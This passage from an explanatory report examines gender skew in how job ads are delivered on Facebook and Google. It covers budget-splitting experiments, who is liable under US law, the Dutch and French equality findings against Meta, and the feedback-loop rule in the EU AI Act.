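| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
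| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

*Shares are of users whom Google labelled male or female.*

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that their method reduced the skew, but the evidence is weak for the click goal. Men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the new figure had a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. They calculate that a change of this size would have brought the original ad to about 400 more women, while targeting one gender at a time would have brought it to over 4,000 more. For the website-activity goal, targeting one gender at a time overcorrected and produced a skew towards men. The comparison also covers different months, so changes in competition or in who was searching could have affected it.

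Including users of unknown gender weakens the advertiser's control because Google decides how to divide the money within each campaign. A campaign for women and unknown users may spend much of its budget on the unknown users. But including them cost less than targeting one gender at a time, and the difference in price between men and women was much smaller. Both methods cost more per impression than the original campaigns.

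The true result also depends on how many of the unknown users are men. Suppose an ad gets 1,000 impressions from labelled users, 54.7 percent of them from men, and 500 from unknown users. Men's true share of all impressions is 55.8 percent if they account for 58 percent of the unknown users' impressions, and 51.5 percent if they account for 45 percent. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities, and under most of them the new campaigns came closer to an equal split than the old ones. They recommend the method as a compromise for advertisers who do not want to exclude anyone.

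### Who could have to answer

The people who can correct a disparity are not always the people whose choices caused it. The table shows who is best able to address each source and who may face a legal claim, although the law varies by country and by field, such as housing or employment.

| Source | Who can change it | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or target | The developer | The developer, and the organisation that uses the system to make decisions |
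| An advertiser's choice of audience | The advertiser | The advertiser, and possibly the platform that offered the choice |
| Predicted relevance | The platform | The platform, and possibly the advertiser |
| Rival advertisers' bids | The platform, or an advertiser willing to pay more | Disputed |
| Users' clicks and ratings | The platform, by changing what it collects or how it uses it | The platform or employer that acts on them, rarely the users |
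| Overrides | The organisation and its staff | The organisation, and sometimes the official who decided |

Users seldom face claims because anti-discrimination law mainly regulates employers, landlords, lenders and other businesses. An employer that uses customers' ratings to set pay may face a claim, however, because it decides the pay itself.

Advertisers can be liable for a skew they did not want. Sapiezynski and colleagues warn that an employer or lender could break the law by using a biased Special Ad audience, even if it chose the tool to comply. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads. This could matter for discrimination because Ali and colleagues found that changing an ad's picture can change the mix of men and women who see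 it. A contract can settle who pays when Meta and an advertiser are both at fault, but it would not normally stop a user or a regulator from bringing a claim against Meta.

### American law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American online platforms from liability for content that others provide. In the housing litigation, Facebook argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The protection does not cover a platform that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that building a biased audience could count as such a contribution, because the advertiser does not choose or see the people in it.

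Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects companies' use of algorithms. In 2023, a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue Facebook for allegedly withholding insurance ads from women and older people, and held that Section 230 did not block her claim. In 2024, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. But in 2025, another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of extremist posts. The last two cases were about harmful content, not discrimination, so they give only indirect guidance on job ads.

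The second legal question is whether a claimant has to prove intent. Under disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification can be unlawful even if nobody intended harm. This doctrine matters most when the bias comes from sources such as prices, clicks and slow learning, where nobody intends to exclude anyone. An advertiser that deliberately excludes women can be liable without this doctrine.

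The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise its enforcement. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close its remaining disparate-impact cases. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own. These steps did not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so private claimants can still sue.

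States and cities can also enforce their own laws. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a challenge to racial segregation in Meta's education ads under Washington, D.C.'s anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws. A local court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so the civil rights group that brought it still had to prove its allegations.

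### Dutch and French findings against Meta

European equality bodies have gone further than American regulators on job ads. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed the ads selectively by sex, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview with a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. The two groups took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which concluded in February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex.

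In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion in a case brought by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and report within three months on what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

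Neither finding is legally binding, and neither body can fine Meta for discrimination. The findings are mainly useful as evidence that a claimant could present to a court, which would then make its own decision. The lawyer interviewed in October 2026 still relied on the Dutch finding as formal confirmation that Meta's algorithm discriminates.

Under European law, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the company can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant against Meta therefore does not have to show that it wanted to exclude women or explain exactly how its algorithm did so. The source of the bias matters less at the first stage of a case, when the claimant has to show a disparity, than at the second, when the company has to justify the practice. A platform might defend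 a skew that reflected qualifications, but would find it harder to defend one that came from a stereotype in its predictions.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act directly addresses one source of bias, feedback loops. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, including systems intended to place targeted job ads. Meta could still argue that its general advertising system is not intended for recruitment, even though employers use it for that.

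The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses on that list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Even then it will cover only part of the problem. Article 15(4) would not apply if shops kept outbidding employers for women's attention on a platform that never updated its model, because there would be no feedback loop.

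### Should a platform answer for other advertisers' bids?

The case against holding the platform responsible is that it did not choose the prices. A shop that bids more to reach women is acting lawfully, and so is an employer that bids the same for everyone. An employer that wants more women to see its ad can raise its budget, much as it might pay to advertise in a more expensive newspaper. If the law required platforms to override high bids, somebody else would have to bear the cost.

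In the careers-website auction, the cost of the correction could fall on the rival, the website or the platform. The rival values 1,000 impressions to women at $0.40 but has to pay only about $0.334, just enough to beat the website. If the platform gives the impressions to the website for $0.334, its own revenue is almost unchanged, but the rival loses a purchase worth 6.6 cents more to it than the price. If the platform charges the website $0.40, the website pays more than it was willing to. The platform could also compensate one of them and bear the cost itself. Imana and colleagues found that Meta's system passes the cost to the advertiser whose ad it corrects, and suggested that Meta share it.

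The case for holding the platform responsible is that it writes the auction's rules. It decides that the highest total value wins, sets the bids for most advertisers, is the only party that can see all the bids, and earns money from each sale. Meta's system already corrects skew whatever its cause, so a platform cannot easily claim that it can't offset the effect of rivals' bids. In an American disparate-impact case, even if a practice has a good business reason, a claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The budget-splitting experiments could help show that such an alternative exists.

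The newspaper comparison also fails for job ads. An employer can choose a newspaper that women read, but on Facebook it cannot spend extra to reach women. It can only raise its overall budget and hope that the platform spends some of the increase on showing the ad to women. Because the platform took that choice away from the employer, it has a stronger duty to make the correction itself. The argument for leaving the decision and its cost to the advertiser is stronger for ads that advertisers can target by sex, such as the state agency's.
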